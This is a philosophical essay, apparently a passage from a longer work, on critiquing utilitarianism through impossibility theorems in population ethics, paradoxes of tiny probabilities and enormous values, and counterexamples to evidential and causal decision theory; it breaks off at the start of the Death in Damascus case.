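A theory can be false even if nobody has a better one. Russell's contradiction refuted Frege's principle about collections before anyone had found a replacement, and many epistemologists concluded from Gettier's cases that knowledge is not justified true belief, though they didn't agree on what knowledge is. Following Lakatos, we can say that we may need a better theory before we stop *working* with a refuted one, but that we can stop *believing* it as soon as the evidence is good enough. A critic who claims only that utilitarianism is false therefore doesn't need to offer an alternative, provided that the argument for premise 4 is strong, but a critic who claims that we should replace it does.

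All the known rivals may also be bad. Suppose someone gives classical utilitarianism a probability of 0.06 and negative utilitarianism a probability of 0.02. They should think the classical theory three times as likely to be true, but they should not believe either. A philosopher who has shown that their theory is better than one rival can easily forget that it may still be improbable, especially if they chose a weak rival.

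If two theories share a counterintuitive implication, that does not defend either of them against a third theory. Knutsson addresses people who are attracted to some form of consequentialism, and he argues that elimination arguments should not decide which form they choose. Someone who believes in an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people can use the same arguments against both kinds of utilitarian, but must then explain why nobody may kill one person to save a million. Knutsson adds that rejecting pure consequentialism is not enough to avoid the objection. A theory that combines maximising value with a requirement to be courageous might still imply that one should courageously kill and replace everyone.

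Finally, a critic may reject moral theorising and judge each case separately. Chappell suspects that many opponents of utilitarianism are reacting against systematic theory itself, and he says that the only way to avoid the puzzles entirely is to stop thinking. Kuhn similarly held that a scientist who rejects one paradigm without accepting another has left science. But people can give up moral theory without giving up morality. They can still deliberate, keep their promises and refuse to push the man, and they need not defend any principle that covers every possible case.

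They cannot escape every puzzle this way, because some puzzles rely on very little theory. The argument about headaches uses only judgments about pairs of cases and the assumption that "worse than" is transitive. Someone who thinks that each step makes things worse, and that no number of mild headaches could be worse than a horrific one, has to give up one of these judgments or transitivity, even if they have never accepted a moral theory.

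## When every available theory has an unwelcome implication

Comparing theories helps a critic only if some rival does better. In population ethics and the theory of risky choice, philosophers and economists have proved that every theory has some implication that most people find hard to accept. These proofs, called impossibility theorems, show that no theory can satisfy all of several plausible conditions.

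Suppose a critic argues that a theory violates some condition C, that C is true, and that the theory is therefore false. This argument is still valid if someone proves that C is incompatible with five other plausible conditions taken together. But the proof means that every theory violates at least one of the six, including the true theory, if there is one. The critic therefore can't reject a theory just because it violates a plausible condition, and has to explain why the false condition is one of the other five rather than C.

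A theorem also limits how confident anyone can be in the conditions. If at least one of the six is false, the probabilities a person assigns them can add up to at most 5, so they can average at most 5/6, or about 83 percent. A critic who is 99 percent sure of C can be, on average, only about 80 percent sure of each of the other five.

### From a thousand excellent lives to the Repugnant Conclusion

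Population ethics concerns choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Classical utilitarianism ranks the outcomes of these choices by total welfare, which is the sum of everyone's lifetime well-being. A life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it counts as 0. Parfit showed that this ranking, known as the total view, implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

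A critic could use this as an argument to absurdity against the total view. But Parfit also reached the conclusion without assuming the total view, by an argument that he published in 1982 and restated in *Acts and Outcomes* (Parfit 1996). With invented numbers, it runs:

1. In outcome A, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100.
2. Outcome A+ contains the same people and another 1,000 with a welfare of 40, who live elsewhere and affect nobody. The extra people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off, so A+ does not seem worse than A.
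3. In outcome B, all 2,000 people have a welfare of 75. Compared with A+, the total rises from 140,000 to 150,000 and the average from 70 to 75, and the inequality disappears. B therefore seems better than A+.
4. So B is better than A.

We can now treat B as the starting point, add 2,000 people with a welfare of 30, and level everyone to 56.25. Each round doubles the population and reduces each person's welfare by a quarter:

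| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 75 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 56.25 | 225,000 |
| 16 | 65,536,000 | about 1 | about 65.7 million |

If a life with a welfare of 1 is barely worth living, sixteen rounds are enough. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the claim about adding people, the claim about levelling, or the reasoning that connects them. That reasoning assumes transitivity and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out, that we can rank any two populations. If we can't, A+ might be "not worse" than A only because the two are incomparable, and B could then be better than A+ without being better than A.

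### What the alternatives cost

According to the average view, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. A+ is then worse than A, because its average is only 70, and the argument stops at step 2. But the average view also implies that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are good, even when nobody else is affected. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, starting from A, adding one person with a miserable life at −50 gives an average of 99.85, while adding 1,000 people with good lives at 50 gives an average of 75, so on this view it is better to add the miserable person.

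The average view also has an unwelcome implication when everyone is miserable. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of −100, adding another 1,000 at −90 raises the average to −95, so the average view implies that creating these tormented people makes the world better. Parfit rejected the view because of a similar case.

Other philosophers and economists have looked for a compromise. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off. For *n* people, the multiplier is

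1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹,

where *k* is between 0 and 1. Small populations then count roughly as they do on the total view and large ones roughly as they do on the average view. Arrhenius shows that this also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Let *k* be 0.9, and start with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 reduces the average to 34 and gives a value of 34 × 2.71, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 reduces the average to 49.5 and gives a value of 49.5 × 1.9, or about 94. Ng's theory implies that it is better to add the unhappy person than the two slightly happy ones. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prove that the problem is general. Given a mild assumption about very large populations, every theory in a broad class of such compromises implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it avoids the Repugnant one.

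Theodore Sider instead described a theory that gives less weight to people who are worse off. If everyone's life is worth living, his formula multiplies the welfare of the best-off person by 1, that of the next by *k*, that of the next by *k*², and so on. This theory never implies that adding good lives makes things worse, but it favours inequality. With *k* at 0.9, two people with welfare of 50 have a combined value of 50 + 45 = 95. One person at 59.5 and another at 40 have a value of 59.5 + 36 = 95.5, although their total welfare is lower and one of them is much worse off. Sider rejected the theory because of such results.

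Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 10, a vast population at 1 has a negative value, so it cannot be better than A. But adding 1,000 people at 5 has a value of −5,000, while adding ten people at −50 has a value of only −600, so this theory also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

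### Arrhenius's theorem

These failures might only mean that nobody has yet found the right formula. Sider thought a satisfactory compromise was perhaps "just around the bend". Arrhenius proved that there is none, at least among theories that rank all possible populations solely by people's welfare. No such theory can do all of the following:

- *Respect dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the one with the better-off people is better.
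- *Treat additions consistently.* If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- *Allow some trade-offs.* For some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one person whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
- *Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.*
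- *Avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.*
- *Avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.* A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The proof leads round in a circle, which is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 1,000 excellent lives at 100 are at least as good as any number of lives at 4 or below, and that another 1,000 excellent lives are enough to make up for one life at −1. Anyone who thinks these numbers are too small can use larger ones. The conditions then imply that each population in the table is at least as good as the one above it:

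| | Population | Conditions behind the comparison with the row above | A view that denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1,000 at 100 and 1,001,000 at 3 | | |
| P2 | 1,000 at 100 and 1,001 at 4 | Consistent additions, no Repugnant or Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | Total view |
| P3 | 2,000 at 100 and 1 at −1 | Some trade-offs | Maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person |
| P4 | 2,000 at 100 and 1,000,000 at 1 | No Sadistic Conclusion | Average view |
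| P5 | 1,002,000 at 2 | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | Sider's view |

By transitivity, P5 is at least as good as P1. But P1 contains the same number of people as P5, and all of them have a welfare of at least 3. Dominance therefore implies that P1 is better than P5, which contradicts the first claim.

Only the comparison between P1 and P2 takes more than one step. If a theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the 1,000 excellent lives alone are at least as good as 1,002,000 lives at 4. That larger population is at least as good as P1, which is less equal and has a lower average. So adding the 1,001,000 people at 3 to the excellent thousand does not make things better. If P2 were worse than P1, it would also be worse than the excellent thousand alone, so adding the 1,001 people at 4 would make things worse. By the condition about additions, adding far more people at 3 would then be at least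 as bad, which contradicts the assumption that P2 is worse than P1. P2 is therefore not worse than P1.

Rejecting one of the conditions can weaken the case for another. Someone who avoids Parfit's argument by denying that mere additions are harmless already believes that adding good lives can make the world worse, so they have less reason to insist that adding good lives can never be worse than adding a bad one. The Sadistic Conclusion may therefore seem less of an additional problem to them than to someone who still thinks mere additions are harmless.

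Arrhenius also considers giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations. The proof would then fail, because a theory could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying that the thousand excellent lives are at least as good as every population of barely good ones. The two might be incomparable. But he thinks a philosopher who cares only about welfare, and who accepts that we can compare one person's welfare with another's, has no good reason to call them incomparable. Someone who also values liberty, for example, and has no way to weigh it against welfare has a better case for doing so.

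### Neutrality about new lives

Many people would give a simpler reply to Parfit's argument, that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. On this view, which philosophers call neutrality, creating someone with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

Neutrality cannot mean that the world is *equally good* with and without the new person. Suppose Ann could exist with a welfare of 50 or of 80. If each outcome were as good as one without her, the two would be equally good, but it is clearly better for Ann to have 80. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that the outcomes with and without her are incomparable, or "on a par", a relation that need not be transitive.

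Chappell thinks neutrality has worse implications than the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock, at least before anyone exists to enjoy it. It also seems to imply that a good enough party for people alive now could more than make up for the absence of all future generations. A reader tempted by the party can imagine Cleopatra choosing it two thousand years ago, in which case none of us would exist. Neutrality also doesn't imply what critics of the total view wanted, that utopia is better than the vast drab population. If the two futures contain different people, none of whom exists yet, neutrality implies only that the futures are on a par.

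Supporters can answer that the party example makes their view look frivolous. Putting existing people first would seem less strange if future people could exist only if people alive now gave up their freedom or their most important projects. This explains the appeal of giving existing people priority, but someone can do that and still believe that good new lives have some value, as do most people who would be sorry to learn that humanity will end.

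Chappell also considers trade-offs within one life. A life of enormously many barely pleasant moments seems worse than a century in utopia, even if it contains more total wellbeing. Neutrality about extra moments is not a plausible way to avoid ranking the first life higher, because it would imply that an early, painless death is not bad for a happy person. Whatever explains the judgment about one life might also explain the judgment about populations, and neutrality about extra people would then be unnecessary.

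### Whether a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

If every theory has to violate some plausible condition, perhaps we should give up the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that each theory designed to avoid the conclusion has consequences that are even more counterintuitive, and that the intuition against it may come from several distorting influences. He infers that this intuition is among the best candidates for revision.

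In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson challenge the usual belief that some familiar theories avoid the problem. They consider cases in which we add people to a population that our choice does not affect. Suppose a million people with a welfare of 0 lived in the distant past, and we can now add either 1,000 people at 100 or a million people at 1. Adding the thousand makes the overall average about 0.1, while adding the million makes it 0.5. The average view therefore implies that adding the million barely good lives is better.

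The average view does avoid Parfit's conclusion, and its defenders can reply that he compared whole populations. But it is hard to see why a million people in the distant past should make it acceptable to prefer the drab future. If the two preferences are equally repugnant, the average view gains little by avoiding only one of them. The result does not cover versions of negative utilitarianism that count only lives with negative welfare, as one of the paper's authors explained in an exchange with Guillaume_Chauvat.

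In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement on the subject. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three claims:

- A theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.
- Other properties of a theory also matter and may prove decisive.

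They did not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they left open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They had different reasons, and some of them rejected arguments that others gave.

The intuition itself may be unreliable. People cannot picture billions of lives, and they underestimate how much many small amounts add up to. They may also imagine themselves in each population and prefer the one where they would be better off, or think of a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. If any of these explanations is right, the intuition is weaker evidence. But people's trouble with large numbers is also a reason to doubt those who confidently say that the larger population is better.

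Some of the signatories doubt that the question is well defined, because it may be unclear which lives count as worth living. Others point out that real choices may never involve such enormous populations, so theories that disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion could still agree about every feasible policy. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, likewise argue that policy-makers need not wait for philosophers to solve the problem. This helps someone choosing a climate policy more than someone who wants to know whether the total view is true, since a false theory can give the right advice in every case that arises.

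The statement also reports that Parfit came to regard some of his earlier reasoning about the conclusion as a "mistake", because an implausible conclusion does not by itself justify rejecting a strong argument. The signatories add that he might never have accepted their three claims.

An impossibility theorem supports the joint statement's first claim but does not prove it, because the theorem shows that at least one condition on the list is false without identifying which. A philosopher who is far more certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false than that the Sadistic Conclusion is false may still reasonably reject any theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The fact that 29 people signed the statement does not refute that position. Some readers objected that the statement mostly reports what eminent people believe and adds no new arguments. Others replied that the arguments already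 existed and that the field had paid them too little attention.

Arrhenius has long resisted accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 2000 he found the arguments for accepting it unsatisfactory. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius 2011), he proved another theorem, which replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition. Roughly, this condition forbids preferring an enormous number of barely good lives together with many terrible ones to a population of excellent lives. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore also accept this worse conclusion or reject one of the theorem's other conditions.

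John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects to how the problem is set up. He treats utilitarianism as a political philosophy about how a community should distribute its resources, and utility as a theoretical construct for comparing distributions, not a quantity in people's heads that anyone could measure and add up. If he is right, the totals in the table of sixteen rounds do not describe anything. But Parfit's argument uses those totals mainly to make the levelling step attractive. A reader can judge without them that it would be better if everyone had fairly good lives than if half had excellent lives and half had much poorer ones, and repeated judgments of that kind lead to the same conclusion.

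Giving up utilitarianism is not enough to avoid unwelcome implications either. Cato, Harada and Oshitani present two impossibility results aimed at deontologists, who deny that we always ought to produce the most welfare. Greaves and Ord (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2017) conclude that any honest inquirer should be uncertain which ranking of populations is correct.

### The devil's tickets

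A similar problem arises when the number of people is fixed and only the risks vary. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise nothing, so that the person dies at once. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After *n* exchanges, the person gets 10ⁿ years with a probability of 0.999ⁿ:

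| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a thousandth of its current value, so it seems foolish to refuse. But someone who accepts 5,000 exchanges has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

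Any theory that ranks such gambles must have one of three properties:

- *Recklessness.* However good a certain payoff is, and however tiny a probability is, that probability of some large enough finite payoff is better.
- *Timidity.* Sometimes, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a very slight reduction in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity.* One gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

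If a theory is not timid, we can always make up for a slight reduction in probability by increasing the payoff enough. We can therefore build a series of gambles, each better than the one before, that goes from certainty down to any probability we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff we started with, so the theory is reckless. The argument does not depend on the devil's particular numbers, or on the payoff being years of life. Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, uses the example of saving lives, where it seems even harder to refuse to save ten times as many people to avoid a minute increase in risk.

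Someone who maximises the expected number of happy years is reckless, since each exchange multiplies that number by 9.99. They could avoid this by supposing that each extra year is worth less than the one before and that total value has an upper limit. For instance, the value of *x* years could be *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A person who maximises expected value by this formula stops after six exchanges, with a 99.4 percent chance of a million years. This person is timid, because they would refuse a seventh exchange even if the devil offered a trillion trillion years. The most they could gain would not make up for the extra risk.

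### What timidity and recklessness cost

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity, which may seem sensible when it means stopping at a million years, is much less attractive in other cases. In one example, a rescue has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, and if it does, it will save 1,000 people. The first change is that a rescue that goes ahead will save 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 otherwise. This looks like a great improvement, because the rescue will almost certainly save ten times as many people if it goes ahead, and at worst one fewer. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 steps, there is a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and otherwise nobody is saved. A theory that is timid about this case implies that this is no better than the original chance of saving 1,000, so it must deny either that every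 step is an improvement or that "better than" is transitive.

Timid theories also make our choices depend on events we cannot affect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone in a distant galaxy will save 1,000 people there, whatever we do. We can choose either a 0.1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people here, which can succeed only if the distant rescue fails, or a 10 percent chance of saving a billion people here, which succeeds exactly when the distant rescue does. The chance of saving a billion is obviously better. But if we include the distant rescue, the options are a 10.1 percent chance that 1,000 people are saved and a 10 percent chance that a billion and 1,000 are. For some numbers that follow this pattern, a timid theory must imply that the first option is at least as good as the second.

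All the timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine have further drawbacks. Suppose a coin toss will give someone either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. If ten billion happy years are already almost as good as a life can get, increasing the prize to 10⁸⁰ years would not be worth making the misery one second longer. These theories also still recommend some long shots. Imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that its past was secretly horrible. If the past was as good as they think, the world is already close to the upper limit of value, and helping everyone alive now would add almost nothing. It could therefore be better to help a few people if the past was horrible than to help everyone if it was good.

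Reckless theories have unwelcome implications about gambles that have no largest prize. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2ⁿ years of life for *n* heads. Each possible number of heads contributes half a year to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. A person who maximises expected years must prefer this gamble to any finite number of years, including every result it could have. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory without assuming that people should maximise an expected value. A reckless theory must then imply either that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible results, or that a gamble can do at least as well as another whatever happens and still not be at least as good.

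Reckless people should also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite one. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough finite number of years is better than a century for certain, the same chance of infinitely many years must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible, and must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and would continue even as they grew more certain that it was hopeless.

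Our intuitions about such cases may be poor, since nobody can picture 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ years or believe that the devil would keep his word. But this supports the reckless theory only to the extent that it weakens the intuition against taking all the tickets more than the intuition in favour of taking the next one, and both intuitions are about enormous payoffs.

Rejecting transitivity would avoid the dilemma, but Francis asks how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if each deal is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity either. They grant that one could fairly take their arguments as some support for rejecting it, because they raise new problems for timidity and recklessness but none for non-transitivity.

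Someone who rejects expected-value theory because it recommends 5,000 exchanges therefore needs to show that refusing some tiny risk for an unlimited gain is less bad than making them. They need to show this in other cases too, not only in the case about one person's life, where refusing looks most reasonable.

### Refusing the background assumptions

Chappell cites both results as puzzles for everyone. One critic replied that the results trouble only people who accept the assumptions behind the theorems. On population ethics, the critic agrees that some worlds are better than others, and that it sometimes makes sense to say one population has more welfare than another. But they see no reason to believe in a single ranking of all populations that holds in every context. They also don't know how to translate a society into a number, or whether it is always possible to change overall welfare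 by a small amount.

This demand is fair, because a theorem about people at welfare levels 100 and 75 shows that someone's judgments are inconsistent only if they accept judgments about real or imaginary lives that fit those numbers. The doubt about small changes also matters, since some of Arrhenius's theorems assume that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of small steps. But later work derives similar results without this assumption by considering risky choices. And a person who makes only piecemeal judgments may still accept every step of Parfit's argument when given detailed descriptions of the lives, and would then face the same choice without having endorsed any general ranking.

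For the devil's tickets, the critic suggested a randomised stopping rule. Before each exchange, the person draws a ball from an urn in which a fixed share of the balls are black, accepts the exchange if the ball is black, and otherwise stops. If 90 percent of the balls are black, they make nine exchanges on average and have a 99.1 percent chance of surviving. The critic saw no need to treat each decision as a judgement about which gamble is better. They wanted many years of life without too much risk, and the rule gave them a balance they liked.

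Another participant in the discussion asked why anyone should prefer this rule to making a fixed number of exchanges. With the urn, there is a 10 percent chance of stopping before the first exchange and having only one year to live, when ten years were on offer at almost no risk. The critic conceded that a fixed number was probably better. The rule is also less cautious than it appears. The chance of making exactly *n* exchanges is 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, and the resulting ticket is worth 9.99ⁿ years on average. Multiplied together, these grow without limit as *n* increases, so the expected number of years is infinite. The rule is therefore a kind of St Petersburg gamble, and a reckless person who maximises expected years should prefer it to any fixed number of exchanges.

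Chappell answered that a procedure someone is happy to follow is not a criterion of which gambles are worth taking. Decision theorists are looking for a criterion, and the critic was in effect denying that we need one. Chappell would also stop after some fixed number of tickets, but admits that it is puzzling how to justify refusing the next one.

The critic's position is coherent, but it has an unwelcome implication. Suppose a gamble would almost certainly produce utopia and would otherwise leave the world slightly worse than it is. The critic declines to say that this gamble is better than the status quo, only that it would probably turn out better. Most people would want to say more than that, especially when choosing on behalf of others.

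The stopping rule also does not refute the theorem, because Beckstead and Thomas rank gambles and do not claim that a person must always choose the best one. Someone who stops after six exchanges may think the seventh would not be an improvement, which makes them timid about that choice. Or they may think it would be an improvement and refuse it anyway. They can then accept a reckless ranking without dying as a result, but they need a reason to choose the gamble they believe is worse.

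## Comparing decision theories by their counterexamples

People disagree about how to weigh probability against payoff in the case of the devil's tickets, but not about what the probabilities are. In other decisions, philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. According to evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would leave them most hopeful if they learned they were going to perform it. According to causal decision theory, they should choose the act with the best expected effects. Each theory has a famous counterexample, which critics often use as an argument for the other theory.

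The theories usually agree. Studying for an exam, for example, is both evidence that a student will pass and a cause of passing. The theories can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

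### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take only the opaque box, or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The person knows all of this but not what the predictor predicted.

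| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, whichever choice the person makes. Evidential theory uses the probability of each prediction *given* each choice:

one box: *p* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000

Taking one box has the higher value whenever *p* is above 50.05 percent, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 99 percent accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

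Causal theory uses a single probability, *q*, that the million is already in the box, because the person's choice cannot affect it:

one box: *q* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000, whatever *q* is.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick thought both ways of reasoning about Newcomb's problem seemed valid. Philosophers are still divided. Of the 1,071 who answered PhilPapers' question about the problem in 2020, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39 percent favoured taking both, and 31 percent gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. A post called *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 21 percent of the 48 decision theorists favoured one box and 73 percent favoured both. When *Scientific American* asked its readers for their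 answers in 1974, about 74 percent of the 652 who replied would have taken one box.

Decision theorists have thought about the problem longest, but they also trained in a field where causal decision theory was the orthodoxy for several decades, according to Adam Bales's thesis *Decision and Dependence*. Their agreement may come partly from that training.

Weatherson's definition requires a counterexample to conflict with a *widely shared* intuition. People disagree about Newcomb's problem, so neither answer to it conflicts with such an intuition, and both sides have looked for cases that divide people less.

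### The smoking lesion and the psychopath button

In the post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Wolfgang Schwarz notes that some philosophers find intuitions clearer in medical cases. In the smoking lesion case, a person who would enjoy smoking believes that it is harmless and that smokers often get cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to forbid smoking, because it would be evidence that the person has the lesion.

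*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in 2007) describes how examples of this sort converted many philosophers, including Egan, to causal theory. It then raises the same kind of objection to causal theory. In Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live among them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

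We can give both cases the same invented numbers. Smoking and getting rid of psychopaths are each worth +10, and cancer and death are each worth −100. Assume that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. The payoffs are then:

| | Has the lesion, or is a psychopath | Does not, or is not |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, or press | −90 | +10 |
| Don't smoke | −100 | 0 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

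Suppose that the person gives the bad condition a probability of 5 percent overall, 95 percent given that they smoke or press, and 2 percent given that they don't. Causal theory uses the 5 percent throughout, and evidential theory uses the other two figures:

| | Causal value | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | +5 | −85 |
| Don't smoke | −5 | −2 |
| Press | +5 | −85 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

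Causal theory recommends smoking and pressing, and evidential theory recommends doing neither. Egan's intuition is that the person should smoke but not press, and neither theory gives both verdicts. The payoffs differ only in that refusing to smoke does nothing for someone with the lesion, whereas refusing to press saves a psychopath's life.

Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if cases like Newcomb's do not refute causal theory, Egan's do not either. This looks right at first. Supporters of causal theory take both boxes because their choice can reveal what is in the opaque box but cannot change it. Pressing the button likewise reveals that Paul is a psychopath without making him one.

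In Newcomb's problem, however, someone who has decided to take both boxes still thinks, by causal standards, that taking both is better. By contrast, once Paul has decided to press the button, he is 95 percent sure that he is a psychopath, and the *causal* value of pressing falls to −85. Causal theory now favors not pressing, although it favored pressing before he decided. A causalist can therefore be untroubled by Newcomb's problem and still worry about the button.

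### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can reply to the smoking lesion by denying that their theory forbids smoking. The lesion presumably influences people's choices by giving them a craving, or "tickle", that they can notice. Suppose that 60 percent of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. Once someone notices the craving, smoking gives them no further evidence that they have the lesion. For them, smoking has an evidential value of 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining has a value of −60, so evidential theory recommends smoking.

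The defence requires people to know their own desires. Armendt points out in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* that it also requires their actions to match their choices suitably. If the lesion sometimes made people light a cigarette after they had chosen not to, smoking would still be a sign of the lesion, even for someone who fully knew their own desires. Evidentialists could answer that their theory evaluates choices, not bodily movements. But they would still have to assume that people know why they choose as they do, which is doubtful for ordinary people but may be a fair assumption about ideally rational ones.

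*Egan and Agents* amends evidential theory instead. When a test shows that a correlation would mislead the agent, the agent gives the bad condition the same probability whatever they do. If that probability is 5 percent, smoking is worth +5 and abstaining is worth −5. But the same change would make pressing the button worth +5, so the amendment works only if there is a principled reason for the test to treat the two correlations differently.

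### Changing one's mind while deliberating

Causalists can also deny the implication. Paul's 5 percent fits the other numbers only if he is almost sure that he will not press. If *r* is the probability he gives to pressing, the probability that he is a psychopath is

0.95*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*) = 0.02 + 0.93*r*,

which is 5 percent only when *r* is about 3 percent. As he begins to favour pressing, *r* goes up, and so does his suspicion of himself.

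James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius therefore have the agent keep updating these probabilities while deliberating. Pressing has a causal value of 10 − 100*s*, where *s* is the current probability that Paul is a psychopath. When *s* is below 10 percent, pressing looks better than refraining, so Paul leans towards it and *s* rises. Above 10 percent, the reverse happens and *s* falls. Deliberation ends with *s* at exactly 10 percent, where both options are worth 0 and Paul gives pressing a probability of about 9 percent. Schwarz also denies that causal theory implies that Paul should press. In his view, Paul should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

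This removes the recommendation to press, but perhaps not the permission. Bales (2018) reports in *Intentions and instability* that Joyce ends up allowing either choice, and that Arntzenius suggests something similar. If Paul does press, he should expect to die, and it is odd to call an act rational when the person will have excellent reason to regret it as soon as they choose it.

Bales tries to remove the permission as well. He assumes that decision theory evaluates intentions, which a person can reconsider before acting. In his version, Lil can press a button that deactivates all androids, and only an android would be likely to press it. Success is worth 5 and death −100. She begins with a 1 percent chance of being an android, so intending to press is worth +4. Once she forms the intention, that chance rises to 99 percent, and the value of keeping the intention falls to −94.

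He then argues that rational people reconsider an intention when much more turns out to be at stake than they thought when they formed it. Lil's life is now at stake, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. She doesn't reconsider again, because the androids' survival matters much less to her than her own life. If she can foresee this and reconsidering has a disutility of 1, forming the intention to press is worth −1 from the start, so causal theory recommends refraining immediately.

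Bales uses some intuitions about cases as evidence and discounts another. He accepts that Lil should not press, and counts it in favour of his solution that it never permits this. He dismisses the objection that a good theory would obviously never recommend even *intending* to press as a "brute appeal to intuition", because he argues that merely forming the intention does no harm if she will drop it. He supports his rule about reconsidering with two further cases. A man who resolved while sober not to drive drunk should not reopen the question after a few beers, but a woman who resolved not to dance may.

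His solution depends on Lil having time to reconsider. If a device read her mind and pressed the button as soon as she formed the intention, intending to press would be fatal for an android, and the causal value of intending to press would again be +4. Anyone who thinks that Lil should refrain from pressing in Bales's case will presumably think that she should refrain here too.

### Death in Damascus

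In some cases, causal decision theory is unstable whatever the person decides. A man learns that Death will look for him tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death works from an appointment book drawn up weeks ago from reliable predictions, and the man will survive only if he is in the other city.

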